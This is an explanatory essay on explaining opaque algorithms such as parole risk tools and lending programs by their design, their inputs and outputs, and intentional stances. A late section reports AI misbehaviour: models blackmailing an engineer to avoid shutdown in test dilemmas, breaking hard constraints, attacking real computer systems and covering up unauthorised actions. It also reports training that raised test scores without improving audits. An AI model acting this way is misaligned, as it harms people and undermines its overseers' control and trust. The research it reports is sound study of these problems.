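# Explaining opaque algorithms by their purpose, inputs, outputs and apparent reasons

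## What makes an algorithm opaque, and three ways to explain it from outside

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that turns information into a result. Banks, employers, courts and prisons use algorithms to rate people, and use the ratings to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or an early release. Some of these algorithms are simply questionnaires scored by a formula. Others come from machine learning, in which a computer uses many examples to adjust a large set of numbers, called parameters, until the results are good enough. People call a system opaque, or a black box, when they cannot inspect how it works or cannot understand it even after inspecting it. Researchers in explainable AI develop methods for making such systems understandable, and some of these methods involve taking the system apart. But people have long explained things they could not take apart. They explain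 a household appliance by its purpose, a vending machine by what comes out when they press each button, and a colleague by what she wants and believes.

In July 2016 the New York parole board denied parole to Glenn Rodríguez, who had no disciplinary infractions in ten years and had a job and a place to stay waiting for him. The board cited a "high risk" rating from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to offend again. According to Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), neither Rodríguez nor the board knew how the program had calculated the rating, because its vendor, Northpointe, treats the calculation as a trade secret. Rodríguez found a mistake in one of the inputs to his assessment but, as The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017) recounts, could not get it corrected. Without the weights, meaning how much each input counts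 toward the score, he could not show what difference the mistake made. He went back to the board with the same faulty score, argued for release in spite of it, and left prison in mid-May 2017.

The people at that first hearing could probably have explained more than they did. They could have asked what Northpointe built the program to predict, and how often it predicts correctly. Someone with a licence to run it could have entered Rodríguez's answers again with the mistaken one corrected and compared the two scores. That would have told him what he most wanted to know without revealing Northpointe's formula. It is less obvious whether anyone could also have explained the rating by reasons, as one explains a parole officer's judgement.

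### Opaque to whom?

In a 2016 paper on machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. Owners keep some algorithms secret. Most people lack the training to read code, so they could not understand an algorithm even if it were published. And some systems are so large, and combine so many variables at once, that their calculations do not correspond to any reasoning a person could carry out. Disclosure deals with secrecy, and a hired expert can make up for a lack of training, but neither helps much with scale, because even an expert with full access cannot follow the calculations.

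In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), the philosopher Carlos Zednik explains how this last situation arises. The developers of a machine-learning system choose its general architecture, learning procedure and training examples, but not the final values of its parameters. Those values interact in ways that make it almost impossible to trace how a given input becomes a given output. Developers can usually look up every parameter, but they are often the first to ask for an explanation.

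In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) disputes that complexity belongs on the list. He points out that aviation systems are also complex but still come with robust guarantees of safety or performance. He therefore regards inscrutable complexity as a choice by the people who build a system, which is part of his wider argument that no system is wholly inscrutable. Burrell and Kroll may be discussing slightly different things, since an engineer can guarantee that an aircraft's control surfaces will respond to the pilot without being able to follow every calculation in between.

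Opacity is therefore a relation between a system and a person. Zednik borrows a definition from the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys, who calls a system opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of the elements that matter for explaining it. Humphreys also has a stronger notion, for cases where the person could not come to know them, given limits on time, money and computing power. Those limits are practical, so better tools can push them back. Read strictly, the word "all" in the first definition would make nearly every system opaque to nearly everybody, so it seems better to think of opacity in degrees. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Sokol and Flach, 2021) does this by describing a continuous spectrum of understanding that depends partly on what the observer already knows.

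Zednik uses the example of a program that estimates the risk of lending to someone. A bank teller who enters the data needs to know what to put in each field and which output to pass on to the back office. The program can be clear enough for that job but still opaque to an engineer, who has to identify and change the variables between input and output to improve it. A regulator's examiner has to establish whether the program complies with privacy and discrimination laws. The applicant, or decision subject (the person about whom the bank decides), may only want to know why the bank said no.

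The same division can arise in court. In 2022 a Massachusetts prisoner named Jose Rodriguez, a different man from the one in New York, challenged a denial of parole that rested partly on a risk assessment tool, the LS/CMI. EPIC (2022), a privacy group that had filed a brief criticising the tool, reported that Justice Wendlandt observed at the court hearing that the parole board knew how the tool worked and that its maker presumably did too. Only the applicant had to rely on outside studies. She also asked how its use could fail to be arbitrary when, as far as she knew, it "could be a random number generator". The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court nevertheless upheld the denial in *Rodriguez v. Mass. Parole Board* (2022).

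Some people may know a good deal about an algorithm while those it affects know almost nothing, so secrecy is not always the main obstacle. In April 2025 ProPublica reported that Calvin Alexander, a 70-year-old prisoner in Louisiana, had lost his parole hearing because a program called TIGER rated him a moderate risk and a new state law allowed only low-risk prisoners to apply. Alexander, who cannot read or write, dictated to a fellow prisoner that he and others had no idea how the scores worked. The reporters could name many of the factors, including age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole revocations. Researchers at Louisiana State University, who had helped to develop the program, knew more. In 2021 one of them explained publicly that they thought the state's previous tool inadequate because it used 13 questions and, by LSU's account, was right 62% of the time.

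### Studying a thing by what goes in and what comes out

Someone with inside access to a system can examine its parameters, internal states or training data. With outside access, a person can see the system's inputs and outputs, and perhaps choose the inputs, but cannot see its code, parameters or internal states. Glenn Rodríguez had very limited outside access. He knew one set of inputs and one output, and he could not try another set.

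Well before risk scores existed, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) that any object, living or mechanical, could be studied from outside through the relation of its output to its input. They define output as any change the object produces in its surroundings, input as any external event that modifies the object in any way, and behaviour as any change of the object with respect to its surroundings. They deliberately leave out the object's structure, and they consider this omission fundamental to the method. They call the alternative, studying how the object is organised inside, functional analysis. (Later writers often use "functional" for nearly the opposite, knowing what a thing does without knowing how.) One advantage of the outside method is that it applies equally to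 a cat and a machine, though their structures have very little in common.

A description of behaviour that leaves out structure can still include purpose. Rosenblueth and colleagues count behaviour as purposeful when it may be interpreted as directed toward a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague and try to clarify it with examples. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose in its behaviour. A clock has a purpose for its maker, but its hands do not move toward any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but it can also be fired at random. A torpedo that homes in on a ship behaves purposefully because reaching the ship is intrinsic to its behaviour. It steers by negative feedback, in which signals from the target continually correct its course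 according to how far off it is.

One can check for feedback of this kind without opening anything. Suppose that two machines both run into a lamp. One steers by the light. The makers of the other, which is insensitive to light, simply aimed it at the right spot. As long as the lamp stays where it is, a record of the two machines' movements may show no difference at all. Move the lamp while they are on their way, though, and only the first machine turns. A person who can merely watch has no way of telling them apart, while a person who can change the input needs about a second. Justice Wendlandt's worry is open to the same treatment. Enter the same answers several times, and a random number generator will give itself away. (A formula that is arbitrary but fixed would pass this test, so it settles less than she was asking about.)

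The clock is the most relevant example for risk scores. The makers of a parole tool had a purpose, but by the 1943 definition the tool's behaviour is not purposeful. It takes in answers and returns a number, and what the prisoner does afterwards never corrects that number. Machine learning complicates this slightly, because training is a feedback process in which the computer adjusts the parameters according to the size of the error. Once training has stopped, though, the finished program may do no more to correct its errors than a slow clock does.

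### The chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) considers how a person playing against a chess computer could predict its next move. He describes three strategies, which he calls stances.

A player who takes the physical stance works from the machine's actual physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, the player could always trace the effects of the incoming energy through every component until the machine printed its move. But there are too many variables for anyone to do this in practice, so people tend to keep the physical stance for breakdowns with an obvious cause, such as an unplugged computer. Unlike the other stances, it can predict malfunctions.

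The design stance requires knowledge of how the machine is meant to work, including its program. The player predicts what the machine will do by following the program's instructions and assuming that every part works as designed. The physical makeup of the parts doesn't matter, and the player can choose the level of detail, from transistors up to whole components that generate strategies. Many everyday predictions also use the design stance but need far less knowledge. For example, people who have never seen the inside of a typewriter expect the bell to ring near the end of the line. Because the design stance ignores the physics, its predictions fail whenever a part breaks.

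By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. Dennett thought that a player's best hope was to ask what the most rational move would be, given the machine's goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), its constraints (the rules and the position) and its information. A player who does this takes the intentional stance, calling the machine's information beliefs and its goals desires, and working out what it would be reasonable for the machine to do. The player needs to know quite a lot about chess but almost nothing about the machine. The machine's best move may change if its information includes a record of the player's weakness for exchanging knights for bishops.

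These predictions depend on the machine working as designed and on the design being good. If a programming error makes the machine give away a rook in some rare position, a player could see this from the design stance but would be completely surprised by it from the intentional stance. Dennett also calls such predictions "very precarious" because the player may be wrong about the machine's goals or information, there may be no single best move, or the player may not be good enough to find it. No human can beat current chess engines, so the last problem applies to everyone. A grandmaster can be practically certain that an engine will win without being able to predict its moves.

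Dennett considers the choice between the stances pragmatic. The same person can, without contradicting himself, take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. The intentional stance does not depend on whether the computer really has beliefs, since the player makes the same calculation whatever he calls the states he attributes to it. Philosophers still dispute what the success of this stance shows about the machine.

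### Three explanations from outside

These ideas lead to three kinds of explanation that do not require opening the system:

- A design explanation gives the goal for which people built the system, how they made that goal measurable, and how well the system meets it.
- An input-output explanation describes how the system's outputs vary with its inputs.
- An intentional explanation attributes beliefs and goals to the system and accounts for its behaviour on the assumption that it acts reasonably in their light.

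Suppose a lending program rejects an application. A design explanation might be that the bank uses the program to limit defaults, counts a loan as in default after three missed payments, and has found that the program identifies most such loans in advance. An input-output explanation might be that the same application would have been approved with a slightly higher income. An intentional explanation might be that the program judged the applicant unlikely to repay and was trying to avoid a loss. All three could be true of the same refusal. The intentional explanation sounds the most natural but seems to add the least here, because a program that only computes a risk is more like the clock than the torpedo.

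These three kinds of explanation do not exactly match Dennett's stances. The physical stance has no counterpart among them because it depends on inside access. The design stance also depends on inside access when the chess player works from the program, but someone who knows only what a machine is for, like the person waiting for the typewriter bell, can take that stance from outside. Input-output explanation draws more on the 1943 method than on any of the stances.

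Kroll distinguishes *intensional* from *extensional* understanding. Understanding a system intensionally means knowing what its builders designed it to do, how they went about it, and why they chose that approach over others. Understanding it extensionally means examining its real inputs, outputs and outcomes. Kroll takes the terms from formal logic, where an intensional definition of a collection gives a rule for membership and an extensional one lists the members. For example, "the positive even numbers below ten" and "2, 4, 6, 8" define the same collection. "Intensional", with an s, has nothing to do with attributing beliefs to a machine. Neither kind of understanding can fully replace the other. A list of ten thousand past loan decisions is compatible with many different rules, some of which would give different decisions for the next applicant, and a program with bugs may not follow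 the rule in its design document. Kroll's intensional understanding also includes a system's mechanisms, so it is broader than a design explanation given from outside.

Dennett takes the word "intentional", with a t, from the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, who used it for the way thoughts are about things. It does not mean "on purpose" here either. The confusion between "intentional" and "intensional" is understandable, because Dennett's rough test for intentional language is what logicians would call a test for intensional contexts. The test is whether replacing one name for a thing with another name for the same thing can make a true statement false. For example, a chess computer may have the information that the piece on e5 is a knight, and that piece may also be the one its opponent likes best. It does not follow that the computer has the information that its opponent's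 favourite piece is a knight.

### What an explanation of the internals would add

Sokol and Flach illustrate the difference with a light switch. A person who knows only that flipping the switch turns on the bulb knows enough to use the lamp. Someone who also knows that the switch closes a circuit, and that the current heats a filament until it glows, can apply this knowledge to many other circuits and will have some idea where to look when the lamp doesn't light.

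Inside access to an algorithm offers similar advantages. It can give grounds for predicting how the algorithm will respond to untried inputs. It can reveal that two programs that have agreed on every case so far did so for different reasons, and may give different outputs later. When something goes wrong, it can help an engineer find the faulty step, whereas an outside tester may only be able to establish that there is a fault. In Glenn Rodríguez's case, rerunning the assessment with one answer corrected would have shown the effect of that error, while the weights and formula would have let him work out the effect of any error, including ones he had not yet noticed.

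COMPAS would be fairly easy to explain if its formula turned out to be short. Access to the parameters is not enough to explain a large neural network, a program built from many simple connected units. Zednik notes that many such networks learn to represent abstract features of their surroundings, and that these representations do not correspond neatly to individual parameters. An engineer who wants to explain the network's behaviour by what it represents first has to find those representations, and a complete list of parameters does not show where they are.

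## Explaining a system by what it was designed to do

Kroll bases his case against inscrutability on the reasons people have for trusting a program. Organisations build or buy a program for some purpose, and before they use it somebody decides that it is good enough for that purpose. An outsider can ask for the reasons behind that decision and check them, even if nobody can say what each parameter does. Kroll thinks engineers who say they cannot understand their own system are looking at it too mechanically. He calls the idea of a purely opaque system a category error, because it treats opacity as a property of the machine when it depends on the people who chose the system and decided how much to tell others about it.

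Kroll gives the example of online advertising, where it is hard to tell why a particular person saw a particular advert at a given moment. But advertising companies spend heavily on the systems that place adverts, because the systems are profitable and do well on measures such as click rates. The companies therefore understand their systems well enough for their own purposes. This may not comfort someone who wonders why she keeps seeing adverts for payday loans, because whether a system is fit for purpose always depends on whose purpose is meant. Kroll would probably agree, as he traces most opacity to the unequal power between those who run a system and those it affects.

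### From requirements to evidence

In a well-run engineering project, developers document why they judge a system fit for use. Designers start with goals and turn them into requirements. Where failures can kill people, they first write down invariants, which are properties that must always hold. For example, a pilot's control might always have to produce a certain response in the plane's control surfaces. Each surface may then need several actuators, the devices that move it, so that the others can take over if one fails. A technical specification then describes how the software will meet the requirements, and engineers test the software against the specification. Some write the tests before the program, so that the tests serve as a specification. In safety-critical work, developers also prepare an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system operates as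 intended.

Kroll suggests that outsiders ask who set the requirements, what alternatives the designers considered and why they rejected them, and whether a bad outcome would have happened under any design or only under this one. A reviewer of a parole tool might ask whether its designers chose to predict new arrests or new convictions, and why. The reviewer also has to question the specification itself, because a program can fully meet a bad specification.

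Much ordinary software leaves fewer records of what it was designed to do. Many teams use "agile" methods, releasing an early version quickly and improving it in short cycles. Kroll complains that these methods favour the most obvious requirements over features that matter to only a few users, and leave few clear points for others to review the work. With machine learning, a team can leave almost no record of a system's purpose, because it can apply a learning procedure to data without first deciding what the result should capture or what it is for.

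Kroll calls it malpractice by whoever controls a system when its result harms people and nobody can explain it. He says the same of failing to make a system reproducible when it should be, so that nobody can reconstruct what it did. He compares this to medicine, where doctors cannot foresee every outcome but still answer for falling below a standard of care. A mistake counts as malpractice only if more responsible conduct would have avoided the harm. Medicine has had a long time to settle what responsible conduct is, but Kroll concedes that for software the question was "almost entirely unexplored" when he wrote, which makes malpractice hard to prove.

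Kroll's idea of design includes a system's mechanisms, so outsiders cannot see some of the evidence. The design documents for a neural network, for example, might describe its architecture and training data. Kroll thinks information about the design process almost always exists but generally does not reach the people who need it for review. Outsiders who explain a system by its design therefore depend on what its builders publish, by choice or because the law requires it.

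### Why not explain every decision?

Kroll does not think governments should control computer systems by demanding an explanation for each thing the systems do. Such explanations tend to describe how a model reached its output without addressing whether it is the right model for the job. He imagines a credit model that has learned that well-dressed people are more likely to be creditworthy. A refusal could be accurately explained by the applicant's clothes. But nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could exploit the model by dressing up for the bank. In his view, a proper review would have ruled out the model before it assessed any customers.

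Kroll also points out that a method for explaining answers will explain wrong ones as well as right ones. If a wrong answer is plausible, its explanation may be too, and people are already inclined to believe machines. An explanation of one decision also cannot reveal unfairness between groups. These are good reasons not to rely on such explanations alone, but weaker reasons to do without them. Reviewers need some way to find out about the clothes, and a few explained refusals might be the quickest. Kroll himself accepts that the two approaches can support each other.

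### Design publicity at the stadium gate

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, turn this approach into a list of things to publish. They use "design publicity" to mean telling the public what it needs to know to judge whether an algorithm's decisions are justified. An organisation has to disclose the algorithm's goal and the moral constraints on it (value transparency), how the designers made these measurable (translation transparency), and how well the algorithm does by those measures and how the designers tested it (performance transparency). It also has to publish proof that everyone is subject to the same rule (consistency transparency).

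Translation is the least familiar item on the list. Suppose an airline wants to predict which customers it is about to lose. It could count customers as lost if they bring in no revenue for a year, or only if they also take no flights. Someone who flies all year on free promotional tickets would count as lost only under the first definition. Both definitions serve the same business goal, but they may lead to different programs.

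The paper's main example is a stadium whose owners are considering face recognition at the entrance. For value transparency, the owners would state that they want to prevent a terrorist attack, and that they want the system to be reliable, fair and not too disruptive to matches.

For translation transparency, the vendor would explain that the program compares each face at the gate with a database of pictures of terrorists. It would also have to disclose how it weighs the two possible errors. The vendor treats letting in a terrorist as being as bad as turning away an innocent fan, so it trains the program to get as many classifications right as possible. The vendor takes fairness to mean that both kinds of error are equally common in every legally defined race and gender group.

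For performance transparency, the vendor would publish the program's accuracy and its error rates for each group. It would say which pictures it used to train the program, whether it checked them for bias, and whether it tested the program in the same setting or a different one. It would also say when the program works less well, for instance in poor light.

The example extends easily to consistency, although Loi and colleagues do not make this extension. The owners would have to prove that every visitor faced the same program with the same settings, and that the guards did not wave the directors' friends through. The owners would also have to announce any retraining, because the same face might get a different result afterwards. The proof need not reveal the rule itself. Loi and colleagues cite earlier work by Kroll and others on technical ways to prove that an organisation has followed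 a secret rule.

These disclosures are meant to attract objections. A security expert might say, for example, that missing a terrorist is far worse than stopping a fan. Suppose 50,000 people come to a match and one of them is a terrorist. A program that lets everybody in is right 49,999 times, which makes it 99.998% accurate. A program that catches the terrorist but also stops 50 innocent people is only 99.9% accurate. If the vendor measures accuracy on the crowd at the gate, the first program scores higher even though it is useless. It also meets the fairness requirement, since it stops no innocent people from any group and misses the terrorists from all of them. People can spot this flaw without looking at any of the program's parameters, provided that the vendor publishes how it translated the goal.

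A counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed a decision, would not have revealed the flaw. Loi and colleagues criticize such explanations more generally. An applicant may learn that a higher income would have got her the loan, but not why the bank should judge people by their income. The explanation is useful to her as someone who wants a loan, but not as a citizen with a view on how banks should treat people.

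It may also mislead her about discrimination. Postcodes can stand in for race, so an explanation that mentions only her postcode may conceal racial discrimination. Conversely, learning that she would have got the loan if she had been of another race might suggest plain discrimination, although the designers may have included race to make error rates more equal between groups. Either way, she would need to know about the pattern over many decisions.

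This is a fair complaint, but design publicity has a similar gap. None of its four parts, as Loi and colleagues define them, requires a list of the features the algorithm uses. A bank could publish a respectable goal, a sensible definition of default, excellent test results and proof of consistency for a program that judges people by their clothes. If an applicant learned that better clothes would have got her the loan, she would know something important that the bank had left out.

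Transparency, like opacity, is relative. *Moral transparency of and concerning algorithmic tools* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2022) defines it as having enough information for a particular audience and purpose. Loi and colleagues say they are writing for the public, which has to decide whether banks should use such programs at all.

### Can a good rule justify a wrong decision?

A design explanation explains a single decision as a step towards the system's goal. This is awkward when the decision does not advance the goal, as when a bank refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it. Loi and colleagues argue that even such a decision can be justified.

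They first claim that some errors are unavoidable. The information needed for perfect prediction may not exist, may cost too much, or may be impossible to collect without invading people's privacy. Some outcomes, such as success on parole, also depend on people's free choices. An algorithm that makes mistakes can therefore be justified, as long as its goals are good and it achieves them reasonably well.

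Someone might accept all this and still ask for an exception in his own case. Loi and colleagues imagine a hospital that allocates scarce life-saving treatment by lottery but skips the lottery for the head physician's son. This exception fails to show equal respect for the other patients. But if the hospital made an exception for everybody who wanted one, the lottery would no longer achieve its purpose. They conclude that the rule should apply to everyone and that the resulting decisions are just, including the mistaken ones. They take this idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who judged economic institutions by their general tendencies. Rawls held that if the institutions are just and officials apply them impartially, people's shares are just, whatever they are.

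However, Rawls drew a distinction that complicates this argument. In a fair game of chance, the only standard for the right result is the fairness of the game, so whoever wins should keep the money. A criminal trial has a separate standard, because the defendant either committed the crime or did not. A court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person, which Rawls regarded as a miscarriage of justice.

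Whether a risk prediction is more like a game or a trial depends on whether there is already a fact to get wrong. For parole, Loi and colleagues could reply that there is no such fact yet, because the prisoner's choices still lie in the future. This reply has some force, though it depends on a disputed view of free will. It has no force in the stadium case, because the man at the gate either is or is not the man in the database. If he is not, the guards have stopped the wrong person, and the owners owe him an apology and probably a seat, even if they were right to install the system.

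The hospital example also leaves out a third possibility, which is to make exceptions for people who can show that the program was wrong about them. An appeal that is open to everyone is not arbitrary, and it does not defeat the purpose of the rule. The man at the gate could show his passport. Appeals matter most when the inputs are wrong. COMPAS applied the same formula to Glenn Rodríguez as to everybody else, but it used what was in effect somebody else's answer to one question. Consistency means treating identical cases identically, and a faulty input causes a person to be treated like people whose cases differ from his.

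### When the system learns something else

Design explanations assume that the builders' aims are a good guide to what a system does. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, thought this a poor place to start. From 1979 he used the slogan "the purpose of a system is what it does", and he saw no point in crediting a system with a purpose it constantly fails to achieve. Beer's approach is useful when builders misstate their aims. A company might say it recommends videos to help people find what they enjoy, when it really wants them to watch more adverts. Loi and colleagues require the published goal to match the real reason for using the system, but publishing a goal does not prove that it matches.

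Taken literally, though, the slogan goes too far. Beer lived in west Wales, forty miles from the nearest mainline station, and the train that took him there was noisy and had no smoking carriage. He concluded that the purpose of the railway was to discourage him from travelling by rail. He admitted that such examples might be absurd, and that it is the observer who attributes a purpose to a system. If a system's purpose is whatever it does, no system can malfunction, and it makes no sense to ask how well a parole tool does its job. The stated aim is still a useful standard for judging a system's behaviour, even when it predicts that behaviour poorly.

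A machine-learning system can depart from its builders' aims even when they state those aims honestly, partly because they have to train it on something measurable, which may not be quite what they want. Hayes and colleagues recall an experimental Amazon program for scoring job applications. Amazon presumably wanted good employees, but it trained the program largely on past applications, most of which came from men, and the program favoured men. If Amazon had published its choice of training data, critics might have predicted this.

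Publication helps less when the measure is sound but the system learns an unintended way of doing well on it. Training settles on one of the many rules that fit the examples, without anybody choosing it. In Kroll's example, a bank might do about as well judging applicants by their clothes as by their income, until applicants start dressing up. The bank's goal, measure and test results would be the same with either rule. To find out which rule the program has learned, somebody has to inspect its internals or test it on cases where the two rules give different answers, such as high-income applicants in shabby clothes.

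### Published intentions for language models

The designers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude face this problem on a much larger scale. These systems are language models, which companies train first to predict text and then to behave as helpful assistants. A parole tool has one job, but people ask a language model for almost anything, so its designers cannot write a requirement for every task. Some companies instead publish long documents about how their models should behave, such as the Model Spec from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

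Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes in detail the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. Anthropic treats it as the final authority and aims to keep its other guidance and its training consistent with it. In terms of design publicity, it provides a lot of value transparency. It is an unusual design document because its main intended reader is Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. Much of it is also harder to test than a requirement about control surfaces. Anthropic explains in *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) that no document can cover every value that might come up in millions of daily conversations, so it tries to cultivate good judgement instead.

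Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and promises to report the differences in the documents it publishes about its models. *SpecEval* (2025) tried to measure such differences across companies, using language models to judge whether models' answers complied with statements from the companies' published guidelines. In the main test, each company's own model judged its answers. Companies differed by nearly 20% in how reliably their models met their own guidelines. A model might misread a rule in the same way when answering and when judging, but averaging verdicts from three companies' models gave similar scores.

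*BMMS* (2026) compares how often models under pressure break the rules that these documents mark as hard constraints. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, broke 41.5% of the hard constraints in OpenAI's own Model Spec, and a newer OpenAI model broke 31.7%. Two models from outside OpenAI broke 22.0% and 23.2%. All the models did better on Anthropic's constitution than on the Model Spec, which suggests that the constitution is easier to follow. Ranking the companies solely by how well each model follows its own maker's document would therefore be unfair.

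Even when a model's behaviour fits a published document well, the document may not be the reason. If other companies' models follow OpenAI's rules more closely than OpenAI's own models do, that cannot be because their makers built them to follow those rules. More likely, the companies want many of the same things and some train for them more successfully.

Consistency is also difficult, because companies often replace their models. Anthropic measured the values Claude expressed in 300,000 real conversations and compared them across models and languages. It notes that each model reflects a slightly different approach to training its character. A user who relies on the constitution to predict Claude's behaviour may therefore need to know which model she is using.

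### Training on good behaviour and training on reasons

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nobody had designed them to do this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Anthropic's own Claude 4 models did it and how to stop them. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all of it was ordinary chat, whereas in the dilemmas the model could act by itself, for example by sending emails. They think the model treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from existing text about how AIs behave in such stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

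Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on about 10,000 examples of similar dilemmas in which the assistant always resisted the temptation. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's responses also included reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. The assistant did the right thing in both sets of examples, so the difference came from the added reasoning.

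They then tried examples much less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gave advice, in line with the constitution. These worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples, with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. None of this material was aimed at the blackmail test, but the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

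The researchers brought misbehaviour on the test down to about 1% by training on enough test-like examples with good reasoning included, but training directly on such cases did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. This is the most worrying finding for anyone relying on published test results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some training of this kind, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Someone who saw only the blackmail score would have thought Sonnet 4.5 had learned what Anthropic intended. Test scores therefore mean little unless the company also discloses whether it trained the model on situations like those in the test.

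Kutasov and colleagues stop short of concluding that the better models understood the reasons and acted on them. Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had done more than memorise it. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think, as if they had learned about a character without fully identifying with it. The researchers do not fully understand why some of their methods work. They ran most experiments on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test.

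Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, gave a less encouraging account in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that training meant to make models behave as intended "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since a few methods can work well on particular tests even if most training generalizes poorly. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. The constitution shows that Anthropic did not intend such behaviour from Claude, but Lindsey's team examines the model's internal states to find out why it happened.

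## Explaining one decision by varying its inputs

A bank that suspects that its program bases decisions on applicants' clothes can enter the same application twice, change only the clothes, and see whether the decision changes. The bank needs only a program it can run again and an idea of what to change. Several methods use this experiment to explain a single decision. Researchers call such an explanation post-hoc because a separate method produces it after the decision, instead of taking it from the program's own calculation.

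### What a record of inputs and outputs can show

Electrical engineers faced this problem before computer scientists did. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby mentions a secret, sealed bomb-sight that had stopped working properly. Somebody had to decide whether it was worth repairing without opening it. Ashby also imagines an experimenter studying a box that has fallen from a flying saucer. The experimenter writes down what he does at each moment and what happens next. At 11.19 he pushes a switch and the box hums at a higher pitch. At 11.20 he accidentally presses a button and the box gets 20 degrees hotter. Ashby argues that everything anyone can learn about the box from outside comes from rearranging this record.

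It is most useful to sort the record by what the experimenter did and what the box was doing at the time, then see what came next. If the same combination was always followed by the same result, the experimenter can use the sorted table to predict what the box will do. If not, he may have missed an input, like a chemist whose results make no sense until he accounts for traces of chloride. If he hasn't, he can predict only averages. With a completely unfamiliar box, he might as well choose his inputs at random.

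The table does not show how the system is wired, though. Ashby gives the example of a circuit that conducts only when two relays are both switched on. Many different circuits do this, and Claude Shannon had shown that an unlimited number of networks can produce any given behaviour. Likewise, one lending program might check income first, another debt first, and a third might look up the answer in an enormous table. If they always give the same answers, no experiment with inputs and outputs can tell them apart. Fidelity, meaning how closely an explanation matches a system, can therefore mean matching what the system does or how it computes, and experiments from outside test only the first.

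Experiments can also change the thing under study. An enemy mine may explode when tested, and a rat learns as it runs a maze. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proved that there are machines with a memory in which, for any two possible starting states, some experiment can tell them apart, but no experiment can establish which of all the states the machine started in. In his example, whichever button the experimenter presses first, two of the starting states give the same output and lead to the same next state, so no later input can separate them. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares this result to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Psychologists get round such problems by using a new rat, and a program's owner can start a fresh copy. A lending program that keeps no memory of earlier applicants does not have the problem.

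### A loan refused twice over

Suppose that a program approves a loan if the applicant has an income of at least 40 and debts of at most 10, both in thousands of pounds. It refuses an applicant with an income of 35 and debts of 12. To explain the refusal, the bank compares her with a reference case, a successful applicant with an income of 50 and debts of 5. It can mix the two applications in four ways:

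| Income | Debt | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (reference) | 5 (reference) | Approve |
| 35 (applicant) | 5 (reference) | Refuse |
| 50 (reference) | 12 (applicant) | Refuse |
| 35 (applicant) | 12 (applicant) | Refuse |

Her low income and her high debt are each enough for the program to reject her application. The obvious experiment, resetting one feature at a time, therefore doesn't change the decision. With the reference income she still has too much debt, and with the reference debt she still earns too little. A careless tester might conclude that neither feature matters. The same thing can happen whenever a program has more than one sufficient ground for its decision.

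### Fitting a simple formula nearby

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the idea that a complicated program may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. Their method, LIME, has five steps:

1. Describe the case by features that a person can understand and that can be on or off, such as the words in a message or the patches of a photograph.
2. Make many altered copies by switching off features at random.
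3. Run the program on every copy.
4. Give more weight to the copies that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few features.

The weights in that sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the program, *g* is the simple formula, *z* is an altered copy of the case *x*, and *z′* is the list of features that are on in that copy. The term π gives more weight to copies closer to *x*, and Ω penalises complicated formulas.

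For the loan, switching off a feature can mean resetting it to the reference value. We count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and ignore the penalty. If all four rows of the table have equal weight, the best formula gives the applicant's income and debt a weight of minus one half each. These become minus one third if every reset halves a copy's weight, and minus one fifth if every reset cuts a copy's weight to a quarter. They approach zero as the neighbourhood gets smaller, because no small change to her application changes the decision. The method doesn't specify how near a copy has to be to count as near, so no single one of these answers is correct.

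Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on programs simple enough that they knew which features mattered, and it found more than 90% of those features. They also used it on a program that sorted newsgroup messages into Christian and atheist ones with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the program relied partly on the word "Posting", which came from the message headers and appeared almost entirely in the atheist examples. On ordinary web pages about religion, the program was right only 57.3% of the time.

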